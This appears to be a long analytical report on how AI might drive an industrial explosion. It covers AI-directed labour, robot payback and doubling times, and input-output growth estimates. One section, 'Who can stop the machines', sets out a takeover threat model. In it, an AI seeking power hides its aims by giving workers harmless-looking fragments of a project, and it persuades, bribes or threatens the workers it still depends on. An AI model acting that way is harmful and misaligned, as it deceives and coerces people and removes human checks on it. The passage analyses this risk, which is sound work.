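Davidson and Hadshar expect a larger gain from better-run organisations than from better workers, but the few businesses that AI agents have run provide almost no evidence on this. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened a shop in the city in April 2026 with an AI manager, Luna, supervising human staff. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, and noted that AI agents have difficulty acting without a prompt. An AI that coordinated a building site would need a reliable memory and the initiative to act when something went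 wrong.

The shop had no customers when someone visited in September and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs had also given another agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a much more favourable account of the café's first two weeks. Neither business was compared with a similar one under a human manager, so their results cannot show whether AI management makes staff more productive.

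### Strain, injury and monitoring

AI guidance is harder in factories than in laboratories. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, lists noise, gloves, dust, poor connections and outdated procedures among the difficulties. In one test that Chinichian and Palm cite, commercial tracking systems misjudged positions by an average of about 17 metres in an area of 1,600 square metres, enough to put an instruction on the wrong machine. Headsets can also cause nausea, eye strain and neck strain, and wearers who concentrate on the display may miss nearby hazards. Researchers know little about the effects of wearing a headset every working day.

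Users' trust in AI advice depends on whether it works. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, AI users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, while people without access became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Bad advice does the most harm when the user cannot easily check it. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people assembled and operated products using manuals rewritten by AI. Their accuracy stayed below 50 per cent, and they lost a substantial part of their time to AI failures.

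An employer can use the same camera that lets AI advise a worker to measure that worker's pace. In a US survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), around a third of working adults reported that software managed their tasks or schedules. People under heavier productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe speed and more injuries, including serious ones. This is a correlation, and dangerous workplaces may monitor people more. A European review by PEROSH (2025), a partnership of occupational safety institutes, also linked management by software to stress, fatigue and accidents when a job demands more than workers can handle.

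Monitoring can raise output without making anyone more skilled, because people under pressure may work faster. If a trial measured only output, this would look like a benefit of AI guidance. Davidson and Hadshar's warning that higher productivity might mean less freedom for workers applies here.

Workers and regulators may refuse to accept this monitoring. Chinichian and Palm recommend that employers decide on monitoring jointly with their workers and collect only the data a task requires. European regulators have begun to resist surveillance of warehouse workers, according to HumanXAI's *Beyond Efficiency* (2026), and Italy's data protection authority has ordered Amazon to stop some of its data collection. Under such limits, a headset could still advise its wearer by processing video on the device and then deleting it. Redesigning a whole factory's processes would be harder, because the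 AI would need to compare recordings from many workers.

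## What would end reliance on human workers and start the robot stage?

Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot stage to begin when AI direction can do little more to raise human workers' output. By then output has grown several times over and people are working about as efficiently as human bodies allow, but demand for physical labour continues. That demand makes it worthwhile to develop robots that can replace human workers and build them in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar think such robots are feasible because human bodies show that human-level physical ability is possible. Evolution is a blind search and probably didn't find the best possible design, and specialised robots already beat people at particular tasks.

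Without robots, growth would stop at the limit on human effort, but employers would have reason to buy robots before reaching it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the labour cost only $3 an hour, it would take about fourteen months. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and idle time, but those costs would have to be very large to change the decision.

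Employers would therefore start buying robots for a job as soon as robots could do it, even if human workers still had room to improve. The start of the second stage then depends mainly on what robots can do and how fast factories can make them, and less on wages. Davidson and Hadshar are unsure whether pay for physical work would rise or fall during the first stage, since office workers moving into manual jobs would add to the supply of labour. Neither outcome would change the date much, because the payback time is so short.

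### How people would hand over the work

Today people and specialised robots share physical work, and people direct it. AI would take over the direction first, and the human share of the physical work would then fall as robots improved. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to keep operating old machines for a time while factories build new ones for robots. Factory work would also require less dexterity than it does today. Binder points out that a robot's tool needs no handle or trigger, because engineers can mount it directly on the arm.

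Partway through the handover, people would keep the tasks at which they have a comparative advantage, meaning those where they fall behind robots the least. Suppose a robot can weld 20 joints or fit 4 cables in an hour, and a person can weld 4 joints or fit 2 cables. The robot is better at both. But in the time it takes to fit one cable, the robot could weld five joints and the person only two, so while robots are scarce, people should fit the cables.

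People would stop working once robots became so plentiful that wages fell too low to attract anyone. Robots outperforming people at every task would not be enough. For example, if an hour of robot time costs $2 and a robot fits four cables an hour, each cable costs 50 cents to fit, so a person who fits two an hour can earn at most $1 an hour. Some human work might last longer because laws require it or customers prefer it.

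### Why early robot numbers say little about growth

Robots could multiply quickly for years before anyone noticed the effect on total production. If the human workforce stays constant, total physical labour grows at roughly the robots' share of that labour multiplied by the robots' own growth rate. In the table, robots are assumed to start with 1 per cent of the human workforce's capacity and double every year.

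| Year | Robot labour (human workforce = 100) | Total physical labour | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 132 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 228 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 91% |

Although the number of robots doubles every year, total labour grows by only 1 per cent in the first year. Davidson and Hadshar expect that, somewhat before automation is complete, there will be enough robots to drive overall growth.

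Robot numbers can also be misleading later on. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, a detailed companion to Binder's article, models how the US economy would switch to automated growth. The robot population rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, whereas electricity and other utilities take roughly four years to double in the main scenarios. Automating manufacturing takes relatively few robots, and building them is easier than expanding the supply of energy and raw materials, so a country could have all the robots it could use and still be short of power stations.

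### What has to reproduce itself

The robot stage requires a set of factories that can together build another such set, not a robot that can copy itself. A robot arm, for example, needs motors, and motors need copper wire. Making the wire takes a smelter and a drawing machine, which need ore, electricity and replacement parts. No single plant in this chain copies itself. A chip factory, for instance, makes chips for the excavators, cranes and machine tools that build the next chip factory.

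Reliance on human workers ends when automated plants can supply every link in the production chain, including repairs and the machines at the far end of the chain. From then on, according to *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the limit on growth is how fast the whole stock of physical capital can reproduce itself. A robot plant that doubled its output in a month would not speed up overall growth if mines and power stations took two years to double theirs.

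Automated production does not have to be self-sufficient at the start. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* begins with a simple model in which investors send part of the ordinary economy's output to a small automated sector. The sector uses these goods to build up its own capital and reinvests everything it makes. At first it can, for example, buy bearings from a plant with human staff. Its inability to make them becomes a problem only when it needs more bearings than people can make.

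Davidson and Hadshar expect early robots to specialise in making more robots, because no other work would be as valuable. In Binder's automated economy, most of the workforce consists of robot arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and mobile machines with manipulators.

### How complete must automation be?

The loop covers construction, mining, energy and manufacturing, so much of the economy can keep relying on human workers without slowing it. Binder argues that industrial growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But even within industry, some tasks may be hard to automate. He calculates that if people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

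If 100 workers divide their time equally among twenty tasks, each task uses the labour of five people. Once robots can do nineteen of the tasks, the other 95 people can move to the remaining one. If they all do, that task has 100 workers instead of five and can support twenty times the output. The rest of production must also grow twentyfold, but that requires only more robots and machines. Output can therefore grow at most twentyfold, and it reaches that limit only once those machines have been built.

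This works only if the people who lose their old tasks can do the remaining one. Binder says that freed workers can supply the missing labour, but he doesn't discuss how many could switch. They might live in the wrong country, or lack the strength or training. The number who can switch has a large effect on the ceiling on output. If s is the share of labour that people must still provide and m is the fraction of freed workers who can switch to it, output can grow by a factor of 1 + m(1 − s)/s.

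| Share of labour that still needs people | All freed workers can switch | Half can switch | One in ten can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 5 times | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| One twentieth | 20 times | 10.5 times | 2.9 times |
| One hundredth | 100 times | 50.5 times | 10.9 times |

The share must be measured in hours of labour, because one task may take far more time than another. If nobody can switch into a job, output cannot grow until more people qualify for it. A job that takes ten years to learn could therefore hold back production more than one that employs many times as many people.

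If AI direction doubled what each person got done at the remaining task, output could grow fortyfold instead of twentyfold. It could also help newcomers learn the work, although the trials of AI guidance suggest that instructions help less when a task is hard because it takes manual skill. AI direction, which defines the first stage, might therefore be most valuable in the middle of the second, when a few human tasks limit total output.

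Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. This is a demanding timeline. If output doubles every year, it reaches the twentyfold ceiling in a little over four years. After that, the human labour needed for each unit of output must halve every year for growth to continue at the same pace. The last tasks will also tend to be the hardest, since firms will have already automated the easier ones. Better robots also would not remove a legal requirement for a human inspector.

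### Could the first stage be skipped?

Binder doubts the assumption behind Davidson and Hadshar's order of stages, that robots would lag far behind AI's cognitive abilities. He argues that an AI system that can do every remote job must already be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation demand these skills. Such a system should therefore be able to operate machines with moving parts.

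He adds that robot hardware has been good enough for decades. Remote-controlled manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people who have lost a hand can farm and weld using a hook with two rigid fingers. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could, by definition, do anything a person can do through a remotely controlled robot. This makes Binder's case hard to reject if AGI covers all remote work. But the argument shows only that AI could match people working through robots, and they are slower and clumsier that way than with their own hands. An AI system could also count as transformative, and coach millions of workers, well before it could do every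 remote job.

Machines that already exist might shorten the first stage further. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's proposal asked why anyone would instruct people when an AI could take over an old factory and adapt some drones. Another noted that Tesla has plenty of cars and lacks only the AI to drive them all without people. Davidson and Hadshar cite a count of about four million factory robots worldwide, and better controllers could make many of them more useful without replacing their arms.

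Converting other equipment would help less. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models an economy that can dismantle buildings and machines and reuse their components for automated production. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, this brings the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Most existing equipment makes things people still need, and much of the rest is housing, which is no use for building factories.

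The early robot boom could even increase the number of people working in factories. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers as soon as AGI makes automated factories profitable. Prices of physical goods would rise in the short run, so idle and underused plants would increase production and hire more workers. Robots could not immediately fill all these jobs, because few exist and the machine tools that make them are also scarce.

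This gives the first stage a different cause from the one Davidson and Hadshar propose. AI might be able to run robots from the first day and still direct people for several years because there were too few robots. The stage would end as robot production caught up with demand, whether or not workers had reached the limit of their efficiency. It could be very short if firms build many robots before AGI arrives. In either case, the first two stages would overlap, and the tenfold gain from directed labour might not fully appear before robots took over the work. Some readers go further and expect superintelligent AI to move straight to nanotechnology.

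### Where robots stood in November 2026

On 10 November, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning what a robot sees and the instructions it receives into movement. The announcement included a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A separate model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which noted that Google had not disclosed the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

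If 96 per cent is the success rate for a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about two thirds of the time. If it is the rate for a whole container, the robot gets each bracket right about 99.6 per cent of the time, which is much closer to what a factory needs. Speed matters too, because a robot that works at a quarter of human speed would be a much weaker replacement for a worker than one that keeps up with the line.

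The trial results are more encouraging on how quickly robots can learn a new job. 宋 (2026) reported in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, saw a marked improvement after only a few weeks of extra training, and little loss of performance when the robot moved to the real line. Laboratory results were more uneven. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 with the earlier model to 93 per cent with the new one, while the rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to only 52 per cent.

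On 25 November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) provided a more direct test of Binder's claim that a generally capable AI could operate robots. It gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, for a total of 100 scored attempts per model.

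OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded in fitting a part onto a cart delivered by conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Although an industrial explosion does not require robots to do household chores, the failure with laundry is still relevant because cables, hoses and seals are also soft and awkward to handle. The test took place in simulation, where nothing wears out.

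General-purpose models have also worked with real hardware. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected an earlier Astra model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with very good results after five attempts. However, the painting had no time limit, unlike work on a production line.

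Robot control was improving quickly by late 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent over the previous year. General-purpose language models took the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

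These results weaken the argument that the first stage will be long because scarce data will hold back AI's physical skills. In 2026 the models at the top of the robot rankings were the same general-purpose models that did office work and wrote code, so improvements in one area now carry over to the other. None of the tests came close to showing that a factory could run without people, let alone that a set of factories could reproduce itself.

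### Who can stop the machines

While people still do the physical work, an AI system needs their cooperation to keep industry running. It may plan every job in a power station, but it depends on the crew to carry out repairs. If miners, electricians and technicians refused to work, the supply of new chips would stop, and eventually so would the electricity for the AI's data centres. An AI that needed new infrastructure to seize power would also depend on people to build it, and they could refuse.

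This is a weak safeguard if workers don't know what they are building. An AI that coordinates thousands of people can pay them well and give each a small, harmless-looking part of a project. AI instruction also makes workers easier to replace, so a single refusal achieves little. People would have to notice the danger and act together, probably while relying on the same AI systems for information about the project.

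Human workers would still have leverage after the first robot factory opened. As long as one essential task in twenty needed people, those who did it could halt production by stopping work, once stocks of what they made ran out. But they would be fewer than today's workers, and so easier to persuade, bribe or threaten. The dependence would end only when the automated plants could also repair and replace themselves, which is also when the industrial loop closes.

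Human rulers similarly depend on people's work. Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability, and that citizens would lose this leverage if machines supplied the wealth and military force. He compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can already ignore their people.

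## How do the model's authors reach a doubling time of about one year?

Once robots can do all the physical work, the speed of growth depends on how long a stock of machines takes to produce another stock like itself. In their appendix, Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways. One compares the value of factories with what they produce in a year, and the other compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the value of its work. Both assume today's physical technology, with cheap and abundant AI to control the machines, and both give a doubling time of about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on the factory estimate.

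### Factories that make factories

A business's value added is the value of its output minus what it paid other businesses for materials and services. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it as new factories and machines, it produces the equivalent of a second factory in one year. If it adds only $0.5 billion a year, it takes two years. US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to add value equal to its capital.

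Davidson and Hadshar print both figures in billions of dollars, but they should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts manufacturing value added at $2.684 trillion in 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official data, puts the capital stock at $5.464 trillion. Both printed figures are off by the same factor, so their ratio is still right. The official figures for 2023 also give a ratio of two years.

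Industry today grows much more slowly than this, partly because only a small part of its output goes into new factories. According to the US standards agency NIST (2024), manufacturers spent about $217 billion on buildings and machinery in 2021, less than a tenth of their value added. The one-year estimate assumes that they reinvest all of their value added.

Davidson and Hadshar then make four corrections.

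| Correction | Effect on doubling time | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Complex factories often take more than a year to build | Longer | Small, because very ambitious projects take less than a year |
| The ratio leaves out the cost of labour | Longer | Labour is very roughly half of costs, but robots will probably be cheaper |
| Automated factories can run day and night | Shorter | Outweighs the cost of labour |
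| AI runs the factories better | Shorter | Divides the time by two to four |

The labour correction could be large. Value added includes wages, so the ratio includes money that now goes to workers and can't buy machines. If robots cost as much as people and took half of value added, only $1.3 trillion would be left for new capital, and the estimate would rise from two years to four. To offset that, the same factories would have to double their output. A plant that already runs more than 84 of the week's 168 hours cannot do that just by running longer. Robots should be much cheaper than people, though, so a smaller increase might be enough. Half may also be a little high for labour's share. FRED's *Wages and salaries* gives $1,024 billion for manufacturing in 2022, or 38 per cent of value added, although benefits would raise that share.

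Davidson and Hadshar suppose that night work roughly offsets the cost of robots, so in their estimate the whole reduction from two years to one comes from better management. Dividing 2.1 years by two gives about a year, and dividing it by four gives about six months, which they summarise as "roughly 1 year or less".

NIST reports that a third of the $5.4 trillion was intellectual property, such as the results of research, and the rest was buildings and equipment. There is a case for excluding intellectual property, because a second factory can use the same designs as the first, and this would cut the ratio to about 1.4 years. But some value added would then have to be excluded too, because part of what a drug company earns, for example, is a return on its patents.

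The ratio deducts what manufacturers pay their suppliers, but it leaves out the mines, power stations and warehouses that would also have to double. This simplification also weakens the estimate. According to NIST, other industries contributed $1,975 billion of value to US manufactured goods in 2022, on top of the $2,425 billion that manufacturers added themselves.

The average for US manufacturing is a fair guide to the industries that make capital goods, even though much of manufacturing makes food, chemicals and fuel, which cannot become part of a factory. Machinery makers had $328 billion of capital in 2022 and added $162 billion of value at 2017 prices. Dividing capital by value added again gives about two years, or somewhat less after allowing for inflation.

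### Payback time and doubling time

The 2.1 years is a payback time, the time a stock of capital takes to produce its own value while staying the same size. The stock doubles sooner if each new machine immediately helps to make more, just as savings double sooner with compound interest. With a payback time of P years, capital then grows at a rate of 1/P a year and doubles in 0.69 × P years. A payback time of 2.1 years therefore means a growth rate of 0.48 a year and a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

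Davidson and Hadshar's summary table inverts this ratio. It defines doubling time as value added divided by capital, which gives 0.48, a growth rate rather than a time. The formula for robots is also inverted, with the wage divided by the robot's cost. Their worked examples use the correct ratio, so the error doesn't affect the results.

Wear and construction time both lengthen the doubling time. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a companion to Binder's article, equipment loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings lose 2 to 4 per cent. With NIST's mix of buildings and equipment, the overall loss is about 6 to 12 per cent a year. Builders commit materials gradually, so if a factory takes a year to build, the average component sits idle for only about six months.

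Let w be the share of capital that wears out each year. With a six-month lag, the growth rate g satisfies g + w = e^(−0.5g)/P. The exponential appears because the machines entering service today came from the smaller industry of six months ago. The table uses 9 per cent for w and shows how the result changes if factories get more output from the same capital.

| Output from the same capital (today = 1) | Payback time | Doubling time, no wear or lag | Doubling time, with wear and lag |
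|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.12 | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 4 | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |

Davidson and Hadshar leave out both the gain from continuous reinvestment and the loss from wear, and they treat construction time as minor. These omissions nearly cancel out, so their two-year estimate is close to the correct doubling time for today's factories. A two- to fourfold gain in output shortens the doubling time to between 1.1 years and about eight months, which also fits their conclusion of about one year.

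### A robot that pays for itself

For the robot estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots appear tomorrow at today's prices. The robots can do every physical task as well as a person, and AI directs them with the skill of the most productive workers. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that it gets twice as much done per hour as an average worker, so its work is worth about $240,000 a year. They put its cost at $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000. At $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months, and across the range payback takes between six weeks and seven and a half months.

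They consider five months too short because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread a factory's cost over ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, the industry must build a second factory in that year and pay for it from that year's production, so the factory charge on each robot is ten times as high. If doubling takes two years, the charge is five times as high.

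Davidson and Hadshar argue that robots could cover this cost at a two-year doubling time, because they would produce six times as much value in two years as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8. If the factory charge made up the robot's entire price, the robot would have to earn $500,000 in two years and would earn only $480,000. The conclusion still holds, because materials and labour make up much of the price and don't become more expensive in this way. Robots can cover the higher cost with a doubling time of about 19 months if the factory charge is half the price, or about ten months if it is a tenth. The lower share looks more realistic, because depreciation was only about 3 per cent of the value of US manufacturers' shipments in 2021, by NIST's figures, though a robot's price also includes charges for its suppliers' plants.

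Davidson and Hadshar's other objection is that building quickly costs more. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and they think a five-month doubling time would require new ones within weeks, a 50-fold speed-up. Taken literally, that figure means finishing a factory in one to two weeks, which is faster than the argument needs. But even one of the quickest projects, Tesla's Shanghai car plant, took 168 days to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, so construction alone took longer than the robot's payback time. They expect the cost penalties to become small at a doubling time of about two years, and they raise their estimate to one to two years.

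Finally, they bring the estimate back down to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers, planners and managers who work on robots today. If human cognitive labour makes up half the cost of a robot, removing it halves the payback time. They give no evidence for that share. It may be high for manufacturing in general but is more plausible for humanoid robots, which companies still make in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering.

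This last step is the weakest in the calculation. Davidson and Hadshar had just lengthened the doubling time partly because factories take a long time to build. Free engineering makes a factory cheaper, but it does not make concrete set faster or machine tools arrive sooner. Halving the cost would not halve a doubling time that depends on construction, unless AI planning also sped up construction.

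### One year or a few years?

Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade" in the main text, but "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix. One year is the better reading because both underlying estimates come out at a year or less, and a later calculation in the appendix starts from one year. Their forum version also says that the physical infrastructure could replicate itself about once a year.

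The mention of a few years is odd because it follows three reasons to expect growth near the fast end of their range. People would help the robots, existing factories could switch to making robots before anyone had to build new ones, and other goods in high demand, such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, have doubled about every two years. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

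These reasons support a fast start more than a fast self-sustaining loop. A solar panel industry can double in two years by buying steel, glass and electricity from an economy that hardly grows. Robot makers could do the same only while they are a small part of industry.

### Using the first stage's gains again

The factor of two to four for better management is scaled down from the sixfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better workers and better-run firms in the first stage. The robot estimate also includes a twofold gain from expert direction, but it draws on a different study, in which a worker one standard deviation above the middle produces twice as much as a worker in the middle. In the tenfold estimate, a worker had to be three standard deviations above the middle to reach about the same gain.

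A gain can legitimately count in both stages if it raises the output of each machine. Suppose a factory worth $100 million adds $48 million of value a year, and AI management raises this to $96 million during the first stage. When robots later replace the workers, the factory still adds $96 million a year, so its payback time is about one year instead of two. This one-time improvement makes every later round of reinvestment faster. Davidson and Hadshar are right to include it because they start from 2022 data, which predate any such improvement.

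If they had started from factories at the end of the first stage, they would be counting the gain from better management twice, because the $96 million already includes it. Doubling that figure again to $192 million would give a payback time of about six months with no new improvement to justify it.

The gain from better workers is harder to justify in the factory estimate. Someone who packs boxes twice as fast halves the labour needed for each box, but doesn't speed up a press that takes 40 seconds to shape a panel. In the robot stage, a factory that is short of labour can add robots, so its other machines limit output. Faster work then raises output only where machines stand idle waiting for it, and the gain from running day and night may already include some of that idle time. The gain from better firms has a similar weakness, since some of the evidence for it measures output per worker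 rather than output per machine.

Worker skill does belong in the robot estimate, which depends on how much human work a robot replaces. But the first stage would change the value of that work. If effective labour grows fourfold while machinery stays the same, and output is proportional to L^(2/3) as before, each unit of labour earns about 37 per cent less, and the robot's payback time rises from five months to eight. Better management could offset this by making labour more valuable.

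Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain in the first stage is compatible with their one-year doubling time only if people build a great deal of new capacity during that stage. If existing factories produced ten times as much, $5.4 trillion of capital would add $26 trillion of value a year, and the payback time would be two and a half months. But Davidson and Hadshar assume only a two- to fourfold gain for the robot stage. At that level of output per machine, tenfold output would take two and a half to five times as many machines as today.

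Yearly doubling might still be possible with a smaller management gain. With a gain of 12 per cent, the low end of Binder's range, the doubling time is about 1.9 years after accounting for wear and construction lags. Cutting that to about 1.1 years would require factories to get twice today's output from the same capital, after paying for the robots. Longer running hours could provide much of that increase, and Binder's industry-by-industry calculation reaches a doubling time of about a year without assuming any improvement in management.

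## Does input-output data on real industries support yearly doubling?

Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that would have to expand along with the factories. Binder includes them in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of articles in which he asks how fast the US economy could grow if machines did all the work and every industry kept its present methods.

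He uses input-output tables, which are official records of what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. As Binder recounts, the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and US military planners later used it to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

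### A two-industry economy

In a hypothetical economy that makes only metal and machines, each industry uses up some metal during the year and needs a certain stock of machines.

| To make $100 a year of | Metal used up | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | $20 | $200 |
| Machines | $40 | $100 |

Suppose this economy makes $100 million of machines a year, which takes $40 million of metal. The metal industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it must make $50 million to have $40 million left over. To produce this much, each industry needs $100 million of machines, or $200 million in total. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, $20 million of the new ones are replacements. The other $80 million can expand both industries by 40 per cent, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years.

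This is the economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output and keeps the same production methods. The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of industries, which here means making twice as much machinery as metal.

In a larger economy, the same accounting applies to every product:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

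In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c, where x lists every industry's output, c is what people consume, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the capital it must replace each year, and B the capital it needs in place. When consumption is zero, only one value of g lets every industry grow at the same rate with positive output. A computer finds that value and the mix of industry outputs that goes with it.

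Binder solved this equation for 398 US industries, using tables for 2017, the latest available. He also counted roads, water systems and public power plants as capital, which raised the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

### The fastest possible growth

With free labour and plants running as they do now, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, which means doubling in 1.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar's simpler ratio implies a growth rate of about 0.62 if we exclude intellectual property and assume that 9 per cent of capital wears out each year. The close match is partly luck, since their ratio omits the suppliers.

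Growth could be faster if plants ran for longer. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce under different conditions, and Binder used the answers to define three higher levels of plant use. If no machine stood idle during existing shifts, the growth rate would be 0.77 per year. If all plants ran around the clock as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance and cooling, it would be 0.85, or doubling in about ten months. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would be 1.38, or doubling in six months.

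No real economy could reach the last figure, because machines need repairs and cutting tools wear out. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between wartime-style use and nonstop running. The room for improvement varies a lot by industry. Construction operates about 40 hours a week, so its equipment could in principle work four times as long. Power plants and other utilities already run for the equivalent of about 140 hours a week.

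Binder assumes that machines lose value at the same yearly rate however heavily they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 with wartime-style use and by 0.09 with nonstop running.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 other rich countries, using coarser data on 45 industries, and found similar results. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This method gives 0.54 for the United States, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables, so the other countries' rates are probably a little too low as well. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but he expects faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

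### What slows growth down

Binder then adds the costs and delays that the first calculation leaves out. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Growth rate per year | Plants run as now | Wartime-style use | Nonstop running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
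| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

**Robots and computing.** An automated economy has to build its own workers. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body works almost all the time and so replaces about four people. The robot's AI runs in a data centre. He also assumes that 10^15 calculations a second is enough to match a human brain, so one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 people. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. In the fastest-growing mix, robot makers and data centres account for only about 2 per cent of output.

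Binder's table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that a tenfold increase in these costs would slow growth substantially. At wartime-style use, it lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, so doubling takes 18 months instead of 11. Yet Binder wrote in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Costs well above his central estimate are quite possible. Davidson and Hadshar put the price of a robot at $100,000, and plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude.

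As mines use up their best ore, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal. The average copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today, so mines must now process about four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's physical capital would take about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that this doubling would raise the capital needed per tonne by a factor of 1.4.

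In an economy ten times today's size, the factor would be 3.3, and the ore would contain about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate grains that a plant can sort from the rock, and extraction takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Industry could switch to aluminium for most wiring before then. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

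Oil is a bigger problem. About half of all recoverable oil is left, around 1,500 billion barrels. Doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the meantime. A fivefold increase would take more oil than is left, and industry would reach that size in a little over two years if it doubled every year, so it would soon need other sources of energy. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

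**Construction lags.** The steel and machinery in an unfinished factory produce nothing. This delay matters little in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, but if industry doubles every ten months, it doubles more than twice while materials are tied up for two years. Binder assumes that equipment waits an average of one month before it starts producing and that the materials in buildings wait six, which implies a construction time of about a year.

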